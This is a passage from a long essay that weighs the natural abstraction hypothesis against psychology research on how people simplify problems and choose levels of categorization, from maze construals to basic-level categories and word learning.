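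On Wentworth's account, goals can't add distinctions that an observer has no way to make. People's senses and instruments determine which groups of microstates they can tell apart, and for a gas those imprecise observations lead to pressure, volume and temperature. Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer, since one with different senses could have different summaries, and Wentworth agreed. It is unclear how much this concession matters in practice. For a gas, an observer would need almost unimaginable precision to do better by tracking individual collisions, and even then the advantage would end almost immediately. In other systems, a modest difference in eyesight or hearing could change the best summary.

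### How people simplify a maze

Psychologists have tested whether people's own summaries reflect a balance between usefulness and cost. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified version of a problem a construal. A construal includes some of the problem's causes and effects and leaves out the rest. Its value is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

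Here π_c is the best plan for someone who believes the construal c, U is how well that plan works in the real problem, and C is the number of causes and effects in the construal. Someone who leaves the couch out of their mental picture of a living room has less to think about, but may back into it while pulling the coffee table. The couch is worth including only if the risk of backing into it outweighs the effort of keeping it in mind.

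In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. A construal could include any combination of the seven obstacles, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible construals. Ho and colleagues calculated the value of each one, subtracting one point for each step of the route and one for each obstacle included. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that belonged in the best construals. Across the 84 obstacles, the effect was large by the usual standards of psychology.

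To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they pass, Ho and colleagues designed four more mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but helped determine which route was best. The obstacles disappeared once a participant began to move, so participants had to plan in advance. The researchers' construal scores again predicted which obstacles people could later locate. Two control groups did no planning. One looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot, and the other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. These groups' memories didn't fully account for what the planners remembered.

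In another version, the obstacles were invisible until participants moved the mouse over them. People tended to uncover the obstacles that mattered for a good plan, and to look at them for longer. Ho and colleagues compared their theory with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and the side effects of searching through possible moves. On every measure, leaving out their theory worsened the predictions more than leaving out nearly any other factor did.

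Ignoring an obstacle is a form of coarse-graining, since it treats all mazes that differ only in that obstacle as the same. But the mazes were already divided into obstacles, so participants chose which ones to keep in mind without having to work out what counted as an obstacle. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how people select from candidates than about how they form them.

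### The cost of finding a good simplification

It is also unclear how anyone could find the best construal. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) points out that calculating a construal's exact value means testing its plan in the full problem. Doing this for every construal would take far more work than including everything from the start.

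Chen and colleagues propose that people start with almost nothing and add details as they need them. A person imagines moving towards the goal, looks just ahead, and adds an obstacle only when it is in the way. The person may then forget the obstacle if it doesn't come up again. When Chen and colleagues reanalysed the mouse experiments, their model's predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with which obstacles people uncovered, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. In one of the memory experiments, the two theories had similar correlations, at 0.95 and 0.93.

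A further experiment tested cases where the just-in-time model and value-guided construal make different predictions. Participants saw a ball above an array of bumpers and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. Some bumpers were certain to be hit but made no difference to the bucket. Others were hit in only about half of the simulated falls, but then made a large difference. The ideal construal leaves out the first kind and includes the second, while someone who imagines the ball's path will meet the first kind more often. Participants remembered the first kind better. Their memories correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model and at −0.65 with value-guided construal.

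This is strong evidence against the idea that people precisely match their summary to the question, at least in unfamiliar scenes they can keep looking at. The goal still determines what they imagine, but they also keep details that turn out not to affect the answer. Chen and colleagues expect that in familiar places, such as their home town, people may also already have summaries from experience.

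The effort of representing a detail also depends on where it is. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the original maze experiments and ran a new one in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*. A person who was aware of one obstacle was more likely to be aware of those next to it, relevant or not, and less likely to be aware of those furthest away. People's awareness also came closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. Averaging each obstacle's relevance with that of its neighbours, as if attention covered the whole area, improved the predictions in all three data sets. A penalty of one point per obstacle is therefore too simple, since it can be easier to notice two adjacent obstacles than to notice one and ignore the other.

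Better simplifications didn't always bring better performance. In the new experiment, participants were faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the ideal. The mazes may have been too easy for a poor construal to do much harm, since participants solved 95% of them within 20 seconds.

The level a person picks also depends on their past choices. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two experiments, with 377 and 294 adults, in which people avoided complicated representations and the effort of switching between representations. A model that included both tendencies explained when people planned well, when they planned badly and how long they took. Two people with the same goal and abilities could therefore use different levels because they had just finished different tasks.

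### Choosing how finely to look

Experiments on mazes mostly concern which objects people include, while others concern how finely people describe a single thing. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives three reasons why people coarse-grain in space and time: their attention and working memory are limited, their goals are themselves coarse, and the environment has a hierarchical structure. All three usually favor coarser descriptions, so an experiment has to vary one of them separately to show its effect.

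*Building compressed causal models of the world* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2024) varied how useful the details in a causal description were. A parent trying to explain a toddler's tantrums could record how many minutes the child napped, or just whether the child napped. The second description is simpler and is good enough unless the exact number of minutes would change what the parent does. Across six experiments with 2,364 participants, people generally preferred simpler causal descriptions but were less willing to lose information that would affect a decision. This was true both when they judged other people's explanations and when they produced their own.

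The most direct test, an experiment in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), let people set the level themselves. Its 70 participants worked towards a series of goals and repeatedly chose whether to observe in fine, medium or coarse detail. The medium level kept enough detail for the goal without the extra burden of the fine level. Participants chose the medium level 43% of the time, the fine level 38% and the coarse level 19%. If they had only wanted to save effort, they would have chosen the coarse level most often. They tended to start with fine observations and move towards the medium level as a task went on, which suggests that people may need to see more than a goal requires before they can tell what it requires. Participants who used the medium level more also achieved more of their goals, but this doesn't show that the level helped them, since a better understanding of the task might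 have led to both.

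## The reply that goals only choose among shared candidates

The participants who chose between fine, medium and coarse observation didn't have to invent those levels, because the experimenters had prepared them. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis think that the environment does something similar for every agent. It supplies a common list of good abstractions, and an agent's goals determine only which items on the list the agent uses. This is the shared-candidates reply to anyone who argues that abstractions depend on goals. It has four premises:

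1. The environment determines a set of good abstractions.
2. The set is small, and its members are clearly distinct from one another.
3. A generally capable agent can learn any member when it needs to.
4. An agent's goals determine only which members it keeps track of.

If all of these are true, agents with very different goals can still understand each other's concepts. An ornithologist and a logger may notice different things in the same forest, but either could learn what the other is looking at.

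In a forum discussion about norms, one participant compared the set of shared candidates to a menu. They suggested that the hypothesis, if true, gives people the menu of possible norms, and that which ones to choose is a separate question. The other participant was fairly optimistic about a menu for most concepts, but not for moral ones, because they thought there were infinitely many valid moralities. Elsewhere, another defender made the same point about systems. Whether someone models the publishing industry depends on what they care about, but once they decide to model it, the industry determines the abstractions. Likewise, someone with a long list of particles and forces could discover that the particles form two bodies orbiting each other, whatever they wanted the information for.

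### Dennett's two gamblers

The reply has a forerunner in the philosophy of mind. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern in data as real if some description conveys the same data in fewer bits than sending it point by point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His examples are printed frames of 900 dots that show five black bars on a white background, with some dots wrong. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, describing the bars and efficiently listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits, so the bars are a real pattern. If half the dots are wrong, the description saves nothing.

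Observers can't find a real pattern wherever they like. Fewer than one in 500 of all possible frames have a description that saves even ten bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than frames. Dennett gives the example of astrology, whose followers see patterns everywhere, although nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

But two observers can find different real patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown's pattern is harder to calculate but wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, and Jones replies that it can't be an illusion because betting on it makes so much money.

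Suppose Jones and Brown each bet a pound at even odds, and Jones is wrong a third of the time. Jones gains 33p a bet on average and Brown gains 90p. If Jones can place three bets in the time it takes Brown to work out one, Jones earns slightly more. Jones is using a coarser level of description than Brown, and which of them has chosen better depends on how much is lost through errors and how long the calculations take. Animals differ in the same way. In an example Dennett borrows from Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird follows single insects, while an anteater only needs to know roughly where the ants are.

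Dennett's view supports the idea that the world contains the patterns and observers choose among them, but it gives less support to the idea that the list is short. A frame with no errors has five black bars and four white gaps, each made of 100 dots. Describing any one of these nine blocks in words and sending the rest dot by dot would save bits. The same is true of any combination of blocks, so by Dennett's definition even this simple frame contains at least 511 real patterns. Accepting only the shortest description would reduce them to one, but it would also favour Brown's pattern over Jones's even when Jones was earning more.

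Dennett also imagines Jones and Brown holding rival accounts of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both accounts generally predict her behaviour well, and when their predictions differ, each is sometimes right. Jones and Brown also disagree about which of her actions fit the pattern and which are noise. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact that would make one account the true one. If so, shared data and equal success don't guarantee that two observers' concepts will match, even approximately.

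### Bombers and bluejays

In *What is Abstraction?*, Wentworth calls natural abstractions a property of the territory. A forum essay, *No Abstraction Without a Goal*, takes the opposite view. In its example, a military scout tells the general how many bombers are in the enemy's hangar but leaves out the bluejays. Every summary leaves something out, and the essay argues that whoever leaves it out is treating it as less relevant to some goal.

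A reader objected that the bombers matter more than the bluejays for predicting almost anything in the distant future. The bombers affect who will control the land and which buildings will survive, and therefore who will live there and what they will do. Bluejays have no comparable effects. The author replied that an interest in land and buildings already shows what the reader cares about. The reader answered that land and buildings are important because they influence so many other things.

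A better example from the same discussion is image storage. Computers usually store each pixel as three eight-bit numbers. Dropping the last bit of each number saves three bits a pixel, and hardly anyone can see the difference. The author took this as evidence that compression depends on what viewers want. But another participant pointed out that the leading bits also survive more physical processes. They tend to be the same in two photographs of one object, in a print and a photograph of it, and in two pieces of cloth from one vat of dye. An agent could care only about the last bits, though such an agent would be very strange.

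This argument replaces relevance to a goal with the number of places that information reaches, which seems to be a fact about the world. But someone still has to decide which places to count. Bluejays bury acorns and fail to dig some of them up, so they help determine where oaks grow. If we count the positions of all the oaks over the next few centuries, the bluejays might matter more than the bombers. Natural latents have the same problem, because they depend on how someone has divided the system into parts. An environment may determine which abstractions are good for each way of dividing it without determining a single list of good abstractions.

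Defenders can reply that some concepts would be on any reasonable list. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood challenged them to name an abstraction that would survive every change in an agent's senses, limits and goals. Readers suggested the counting numbers, "bigger" and "smaller", "full" and "empty", and "underwater", and someone else suggested atoms, food and agents. Numbers are probably the strongest candidates, but even they require choosing a level first. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on a floor are three objects, or many thousands if one counts threads. One also can't tell from any single object that there are three, so "three" isn't redundant over the objects in the way that a gear's speed is redundant over patches of the gear.

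### How short the list has to be

No theorem shows that natural abstractions are discrete, and at many scales they may shade into one another. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* responds to Steiner's worry that there are too many by suggesting that naturalness comes in degrees, which would allow us to rank them. A concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured by algorithms that learn efficiently about our universe, with more efficient algorithms given more weight. This ranking would help if a few concepts scored far above the rest. If hundreds of similar concepts had nearly equal scores, small changes in the weights would reorder them, and anyone using the ranking would have to defend one set of weights.

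The list of candidates doesn't have to be very short. If each of a teacher's examples rules out half of the remaining candidates, five examples are enough to identify one of twenty, and twenty are enough to identify one of a million. It matters much more that the candidates are distinct. If two concepts give different answers in only one case in a thousand, a learner who sees cases at random needs about 700 to have an even chance of seeing one that distinguishes them. So the reply could still hold if there are a great many natural abstractions, but not if many of them are nearly the same.

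Wentworth also relies more on natural abstractions being distinct than on how many there are. He accepts that limited agents use only some of them, and that two such agents will share more if they have similar senses and goals. But he predicts that agents' abstractions will not vary along a continuum of slight differences. This gives the hypothesis some content even for animals and simple machines.

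### The honeybee's dance

Honeybees returning to the hive dance to tell other bees where flowers are. Harwood uses the dance to question whether capable agents converge on the same abstractions. Bees respond to the difference between a dance for nearby flowers and one for more distant flowers because they need nectar. People don't naturally form this abstraction. A defender could say that people learn it easily once someone describes it, and that this is evidence for the hypothesis, since people and bees have very different minds. Harwood answers that he would learn it only if he specifically valued understanding bees, and that even the people who valued this highly needed years of study.

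The bee example combines being taught a concept with discovering one. A child can be taught what the dance means in a few minutes, but Karl von Frisch, the zoologist who decoded it, published a mistaken interpretation in the 1920s and corrected it about twenty years later. The example is good evidence that an agent "can learn any member when it needs to" if that means learning from someone who already has the concept. But it also shows that working out an unfamiliar agent's concept from its behaviour can take a talented person decades. Nobody can teach people a machine's concepts until somebody, perhaps the machine itself, can explain them.

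A reader argued that Harwood had chosen the wrong abstraction. Bees don't use the metric system, and the distance at which they change their dance may depend on the wind and on how much effort the flight takes. Metres aren't natural either, the reader said, because other cultures have measured in cubits and stadia. The natural abstraction is distance, which people and bees both use. This seems right but incomplete. People could decode the dance because they already had the concepts of distance, direction and food, and only had to discover which movement stood for which. But the reader's argument also means that agents can share the concept of distance and still divide distances at different points, and a bee has to know those points to read the dance.

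### The charge of triviality

Harwood's wider complaint in *Abstractions are not Natural* is that defenders can explain away every failure to converge. They can say that an agent with a black-and-white camera has no concept of blue because its camera can't detect it, and that someone on an isolated island has no concept of a laptop because they have never seen one. They can say that a tarantula will never understand Bulgaria, however much it is exposed to the country, because its brain is too small. They can also say that agents with different goals may need different groupings of the same cells. If defenders excuse all these cases, they are claiming only that agents with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals will share abstractions. Harwood thinks this is dangerously close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", which says that agents exactly alike in every respect will have the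 same abstractions.

Wentworth accepted only one of the conditions, that the agents must live in mostly the same environment. Similar senses help, but a capable agent can do without them. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as people's abilities grew. Other readers mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to speak, and the deafblind people who follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Wentworth said that the agents' limits and goals don't have to be similar at all. They only have to reward fairly general abilities, which the agent must then acquire.

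This answer avoids triviality because it predicts agreement between agents that share almost nothing except their environment. But it relies heavily on the idea of general ability. Wentworth says that a fully general agent must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment. If that is part of what "general" means, then general agents can learn any member of the set by definition. To avoid this, researchers would need a separate test of ability, such as how many different tasks an agent can complete with a given amount of time and data. They could then check whether the agents that do well on the test also have the same concepts.

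### Reasoning that is cheap and correct

Wentworth does connect ability with abstractions. He thinks that an agent that doesn't use the natural abstractions either reasons at a lower level or uses an abstraction that doesn't match the world. Lower-level reasoning gives correct answers but can take exponentially more computing power or data. A mismatched abstraction leads to wrong predictions and less effective actions. Reasoning both correctly and efficiently therefore requires using natural abstractions. Even an agent that wanted particular atoms in particular places would use them, because it would have no better way to get the atoms there.

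Dennett gives an example of how much computation a higher-level description can save. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is either on or off, and a single rule determines its next state from the number of its neighbours that are on. Anyone who applies the rule can predict everything in the grid exactly. But one could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of patterns in the grid, and that computer could play chess. Someone who realized this could predict its moves by looking for good ones, as they would with any opponent. Someone who applied the rule would have to update a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps. That is roughly 10¹⁸ updates, which would take about thirty years at a billion updates a second.

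The chess-playing grid also shows a limit of this argument. Small patterns called gliders move across the grid, and larger patterns called eaters can destroy them. An observer can describe the same cells as gliders and eaters, as a computer that reads and writes symbols, or as a chess player. Each description takes far less computation to use than the rule for single cells and is usually correct, though the program may play a bad move and stray debris may break the machine. An opponent needs the chess description, while an engineer worried about debris needs the one in terms of gliders. An agent that wants to be correct with little computation has to use at least one of these levels, but those two requirements don't determine which.

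### Preparing for goals that come later

Because an abstraction takes few resources to use, an agent has a reason to use it for its current goal. Wentworth argues separately that many agents will learn abstractions before they need them. He imagines a board game in which the players don't find out how to win until late on. Until then, they do best to gather resources, information and tools that would help under almost any rules. Some goals put an agent in the same position, because its immediate aims depend on things it doesn't yet know. Such an agent will benefit from learning many natural abstractions in advance and from being able to learn others quickly.

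Wentworth thinks people have this kind of general intelligence, and any AI capable enough to be dangerous or very useful would have it too. Neither people nor the AI would keep track of every natural abstraction, because the world contains too many things. But if an AI came to care about some odd arrangement of molecules, people could probably understand the concept once they paid attention to it. The AI would probably already know most general properties of human beings, because these are relevant to so much else, though it might know little about any particular person.

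The argument works only for agents whose training or surroundings reward breadth. Steiner suggests that people and neural networks may be too lazy to develop that breadth. Once a learner has found one way to solve a problem, finding another doesn't improve its score, so it tends to stop looking. He adds that this laziness is useful because it saves effort. Wentworth counts a useful abstraction as natural only if systems made of many parts and shaped by many small improvements would converge on it, and he notes that small improvements can't reach every useful structure. There may therefore be good abstractions that no evolved or trained agent will find without help, and these wouldn't be on the shared list.

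### What an agent with many goals has to track

If general ability meant being ready for every possible goal, only the microstate would be an adequate abstraction. In Harwood's grid, for example, six well-chosen goals put every cell in its own group. The reply therefore needs a narrower idea of generality, and the dispute about gas pressure suggests one. Noise and imprecise measurements make most details useless for predicting anything much later, so an agent can ignore those details whatever its goals are.

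A noisy version of the grid shows how this could work. Suppose that the 36 cells form four regions and that nobody can flip a cell. Each region has a prevailing colour, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing at each step. Each cell has a 10% chance at each step of getting a new random draw, which decides whether it matches its region's colour. After 100 steps, a region's original colour is still the right guess 99% of the time, but only about one cell in 38,000 has not had a new draw. Anyone predicting the grid 100 steps ahead therefore needs just four bits, one for each region's colour, whichever cells they care about.

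Noise supports the reply here, but only for distant predictions. Two steps ahead, 81% of the cells have had no fresh draw, so someone who needs to predict a particular cell should look at that cell. Noise also limits control much less than it limits prediction. If agents could flip the cells, as they can in Harwood's game, they could correct each exception as it appeared, and an agent that wanted a detailed picture would again have to track all 36 cells.

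Greater ability often brings finer instruments and control, which make more details worth tracking. A chip manufacturer has to care about impurities that never mattered to a blacksmith. In Soto's extreme case, somebody's survival depends on the position of one electron, so an agent who wants to save them has a reason to track it. This complicates the idea that more capable agents converge. As agents become more capable, they may share more of the list of candidate abstractions while that list grows to include finer ones.

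Even when noise removes the fine details for everyone, it only determines the finest level worth using. In the noisy grid, that level is the four regional colours. An agent that cares about one region needs only that region's colour, and an agent that wants to know whether most of the regions are black needs only a yes or no. Their goals determine which of these coarser descriptions each agent uses, as they would without the noise.

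### How much agents converge in practice

By the end of his debate with Wentworth, Soto accepted that learning could gradually remove many of the differences between observers. People can't see infrared, but with a thermal camera they can follow it almost as if they could. Two agents that kept extending their senses in this way might end up with very similar abstractions, whatever they started with. Soto was still unsure how similar they would be in quantitative terms.

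This reply matters for Wentworth's proposal that researchers use an understanding of natural abstractions to find the concepts inside an AI and redirect its goals. Soto pointed out that a goal the AI developed during training might reshape some of its concepts, and that if this happened easily enough, researchers would need a trillion checks to keep up. He guessed that concepts depend on goals much less than that, but he had no measurement. He also considered defining a natural abstraction as a summary that is good on average across most observers and goals. But if observers' best summaries differ widely, the average won't be very informative about a particular observer.

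Alex Altair, who discussed the problem with Harwood, suggested measuring how quickly abstractions change as goals change. Perhaps a small change in an agent's goal changes its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in abstractions requires an exponentially different goal. Harwood found this promising but knew of no work on it.

In Altair's own grid, one goal calls for tracking the halves and the other for tracking the rim and the centre. The two goals require different colours in 18 of the 36 cells. Suppose we start with the first goal and switch those 18 cells to the second goal's colours one at a time, spreading the changes evenly over the grid. After one change, a short program that tracks the halves still earns 35 points out of 36. After nine, it earns 27, the same as a program that tracks the rim and the centre, which is better from then on. The best short program therefore stays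 the same for the first eight or nine changes, and then a program with an entirely different abstraction becomes the best. Altair's suggestion holds for most small changes in this example, but not for a change near the tipping point.

Wentworth has said that one of the clearest possible refutations of the hypothesis would be for agents with general abilities to fail to converge when they share mostly the same environment but differ in their limits, training pressures or goals. Harwood describes a similar test for a single concept. Suppose the islander moves to a city, takes a job as a programmer and uses a laptop for ten hours a day. If he still has no concept of a laptop, then either the hypothesis is false or "laptop" isn't a natural abstraction. Defenders could avoid refutation by choosing the second explanation for any missing concept, unless they say beforehand which concepts they consider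 natural.

Harwood also suggests, more modestly, that the world has an objective set of good abstractions but many agents won't use them. For example, general relativity may be the correct way to think about gravity, but plenty of intelligent people never learn it because Newton's theory is enough for everything they want to do. To show that agents converge, someone would need to prove that no agent can reliably achieve its goals without the abstractions in the set. Harwood didn't know of such a proof, and general relativity would be a counterexample for most everyday purposes.

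### What the reply concedes about levels

People who make this reply defend mutual understanding but give up the claim that the world chooses the level. Jones's and Brown's patterns could both be on the shared list, as could gliders and chess moves. Under Wentworth's argument, two agents could still use parts of the list that are at different levels.

The publishing industry version of the reply contains the same concession, though it is less obvious. In that version, people's concerns determine which system they model, and the system determines the abstractions. But choosing a system often includes choosing a level. Someone who decides to model a forest still has to choose among its trees, its populations and the ecosystem.

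The abstraction an agent uses is at least some evidence about its goals. *No Abstraction Without a Goal* gives the example of a scout who returns from the enemy's camp with a poem about nature. The general can infer that the scout probably wants something other than to win the war. The inference is weak for widely useful abstractions, because many different goals would lead an agent to use them. A scout who reports on the local wildlife may love nature, or may have heard that the supply train is late and the army will have to hunt for food.

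A shared abstraction can also hide a disagreement. In the discussion that included the publishing industry, a defender imagined six detailed states of the world, a to f, and a coarser description that groups a, b and c as x and the others as y. One agent prefers a to b and b to c, the other has the opposite order, and both find d, e and f far worse. At the coarser level, they agree that x is better than y. The other participant in the discussion replied with a case in which a is their own ideal world, c is a flatworm's ideal world, and b is the world as it is. They wouldn't be satisfied with c just because it was in the same group as a.

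The coarser description is good enough if the differences within x matter little to the agent affected by the result. If the agent values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 8, a random choice among them gives it 9 on average, so it loses little by asking for x. If it values them at 10, 5 and 1, the average is about 5.3, so it has a strong reason to specify the detailed state. Both agents understand both descriptions in either case.

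## How people settle on a level

People seldom have to discuss which level of description to use. Someone who points at a Dalmatian in the park and asks what it is will usually hear "a dog", even from a friend who knows that "a Dalmatian" and "a mammal" are also correct. People live in much the same world but need different things from it, so how they name things is good evidence about whether the shared-candidates reply is right. If it is, they should draw on the same categories, and those who use different levels should be able to learn each other's.

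### The basic level

Psychologists call the level at which people most readily name things the basic level. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, set out to show that it reflects how attributes cluster in the world. Creatures with feathers, for example, are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are. The researchers gave 200 students the names of categories such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair", with 90 seconds to list the attributes of each. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists wherever they all agreed. In the results below, the middle and specific figures are averages over several categories of the same kind:

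| Example | General | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Tree, oak, white oak | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Bird, eagle, bald eagle | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For man-made things, the number of shared attributes rises most at the middle level. The judges accepted no attributes as true of all furniture, but they accepted about seven each for chairs, tables and lamps, and on average less than one more for specific kinds of these. The middle level also stood out on other measures. Students described only one body movement that people make with furniture in general, but about 12 for a chair, table or lamp, and about the same number for the specific kinds. The average of two chairs' outlines still looks like a chair, while the average of a chair's and a bed's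 usually doesn't look like any particular object.

Rosch and colleagues explain the basic level as the one whose categories have the highest cue validity. An attribute's cue validity for a category is the probability that something with that attribute belongs to the category. A category's cue validity is the sum of these probabilities over the attributes its members share. Suppose furniture has one shared attribute, and 90% of the things with it are furniture. Chairs share seven attributes, and 60% of the things with any one of them are chairs. Kitchen chairs share eight, but other chairs have most of these too, so only 20% of the things with any one of them are kitchen chairs. The totals are 0.9 for furniture, 4.2 for chairs and 1.6 for kitchen chairs.

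This works only because each category has its own list of attributes. Every chair is also a piece of furniture, so an object with any given attribute is at least as likely to be furniture as to be a chair. A sum over one fixed list would therefore always favour the most general category.

The conditions for a natural latent suggest another reason why a middle level might stand out, if the parts are an animal's features. Any feature reveals that the creature is an animal, but "animal" doesn't mediate between the features, because someone who knows only that it's an animal can still use feathers to predict wings. "Robin" mediates better, but a wing alone may not distinguish a robin from a sparrow. "Bird" comes closer to meeting both conditions. As before, the result depends on the parts, so "robin" may do better for someone who can recognize a robin by its song, its breast or the way it hops.

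The basic level is also a strong default. Students took 535 milliseconds on average to confirm that a picture matched a basic word, 591 for a more general word and 659 for a more specific one. When they wrote names under pictures, about 99% of the names were basic, whatever else was in the packet. Some students could have distinguished the hammer from every other picture by writing "tool". Others had two kinds of hammer in the packet and needed a name like "claw hammer" to tell them apart. Nearly all the students wrote "hammer", so they weren't simply choosing the coarsest name that would distinguish the pictures. But nobody had to find a picture from these names, so the experiment doesn't show what people would say to a carpenter who needed a particular hammer.

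Children use the basic level early. Three-year-olds were asked to point to the two pictures out of three that showed the same kind of thing. They were right 99% of the time with sets such as two cats and a car, and 55% of the time with sets such as a cat, a dog and a car. Guessing would give 33%. They could name the basic-level pairs, such as the two cats, only 65% of the time, so they weren't just matching words they knew. American Sign Language had fewer fixed signs for objects than English had words, but it had signs for 90% of the basic categories of man-made things in the study, compared with 33% of the general ones and 8% of the specific ones.

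Living things were the exception, since the students already listed nearly all the attributes at the level of "tree" and "bird". Rosch and colleagues had expected "oak" and "eagle" to be basic, because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had found that people in traditional societies mainly name plants and animals at about that level.

### How expertise changes the level

The students lived in a city and may not have known what distinguishes an oak from a maple. Such knowledge can matter a lot. One participant in the same research, a former aeroplane mechanic, listed far more attributes of aeroplanes than the others did. He pictured an aeroplane's underside and engines, while they pictured it from above or from the side.

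Rosch and colleagues concluded that the basic level depends both on how attributes cluster and on what people know about them. People can overlook or exaggerate a correlation between attributes, but they can't create one that isn't there. Expertise can also make the basic level only so fine, because at some point the new categories have more attributes in common than attributes that distinguish them. Even the mechanic thought that single-engined and twin-engined Cessnas were much alike.

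Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested the effect of knowledge on 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices about the other's animals. In their own field, experts listed almost as many new attributes for specific kinds, such as robins, as for the basic category, but in the other field they listed far fewer for the specific kinds. They also recognized specific kinds in their own field as quickly as the basic category.

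When they had to name pictures as quickly as possible, however, birdwatchers used specific names for 74% of the birds, while dog experts named the breed of only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that this is because birdwatchers have to identify species quickly, while dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two kinds of dog. If so, the level people use depends on what they do with their knowledge as well as on how much they have. But only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures, so the group may also have known those breeds less well.

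Outside their own field, the experts used specific names only 21% of the time. But when the researchers later asked for specific names, the experts could give them for about 97% of the pictures. Novices and experts therefore had largely the same candidates available but used different ones, as the shared-candidates reply predicts. This was an easy test, since the pictures showed common birds and popular breeds.

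Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, describe the same downward shift in people who specialize in recognizing birds, cars or dogs. The default can also change without expertise. In *Familiarity effects on categorization levels of faces and objects* (2009), people identified familiar faces and objects as individuals by default, and were slower and less accurate at confirming the basic category of a familiar thing than of an unfamiliar one. Having a finer description ready may therefore make a coarser one harder to use.

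### Oaks and trees in two cultures

The Itzaj Maya live in the Petén rainforest of Guatemala, where they have traditionally farmed, hunted and managed the forest. They know its plants and animals far better than most American students know theirs. If familiarity determines the level, the Itzaj should favour "oak" where the students favour "tree". *Does rank have its privilege?* (Coley, Medin and Atran, 1997) compared inference, rather than naming, in 15 Itzaj aged 54 to 80 and groups of 30 American students.

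*Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) explains a method for finding the level people favour for inference. A student might read that all trout have a certain enzyme, then rate how likely it is that all fish have it. An Itzaj participant might hear that all green agoutis, a kind of rodent, are susceptible to an unfamiliar disease, then say whether all other agoutis are too. The favoured level is the most general one at which people are still confident, and above it their confidence drops sharply.

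Both groups favoured the level of oak and trout. They were about as confident generalizing from white oaks to all oaks as they were making narrower inferences, but much less confident generalizing from oaks to all trees. Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), in *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, found the same drop among 12 Itzaj and 21 people raised in Michigan. Familiarity seemed to have a smaller effect. The Michigan participants were more willing to extend a property to all trees than to all plants, while the Itzaj treated both inferences as about equally weak.

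The same person may therefore find different levels most useful for different tasks. The American students knew most about trees in general but generalized most confidently about oaks. *Knowledge, expectations, and inductive reasoning within conceptual hierarchies* (2004) reports the same difference between knowledge and generalization for living things, which a single measure of a person's preferred level would have missed.

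The students must have relied on more than what they knew about oaks. Coley and colleagues suggest that they also used expectations, which come partly from language. "Oak" is a single word, while the form of "red oak" marks it as a kind of oak. Someone who has never looked closely at an oak can infer from the name that oaks have something important in common.

Children readily make inferences of this kind. Rhodes (2025) reviews research on how they interpret general statements about a category, such as "Zarpies love to eat flowers", where Zarpies are an invented group. Children may infer that many Zarpies love to eat flowers and that they would grow up to do so in any environment. Some of these effects don't depend on what the statement is about.

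Atran and colleagues think that language isn't the whole explanation. They argue that people everywhere assume each kind of living thing has an inner nature that causes its appearance and behaviour, and that this assumption may be a product of evolution. That would explain why people with very different knowledge and needs favour the same level. But it would make their agreement weaker evidence that every capable agent would favour it, because a machine might have neither the assumption nor the words. The agreement could still originally come from the world. Oaks share ancestry and many hidden properties, so a tendency to generalize about them would often lead to correct predictions.

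### Learning which level a word names

Before people can use words to share a level of description, they have to learn which level each word names. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". Pointing at more rabbits doesn't show which meaning is right, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts.

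A child who hears "dog" as a Dalmatian runs past has a similar problem, because the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals in general. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, propose that learners give each candidate meaning a probability and revise it with every example. A child who instead assumed that new words always name basic-level categories would learn "dog" immediately but would never learn "Dalmatian" or "animal".

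The learner starts with a prior weight for each candidate, which can include a preference for basic-level categories. The learner then assumes that the examples are random draws from the category the word names. If the category has K members, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/K, and the chance of drawing n particular examples in a row is 1/Kⁿ. For any category that contains all the examples, this gives

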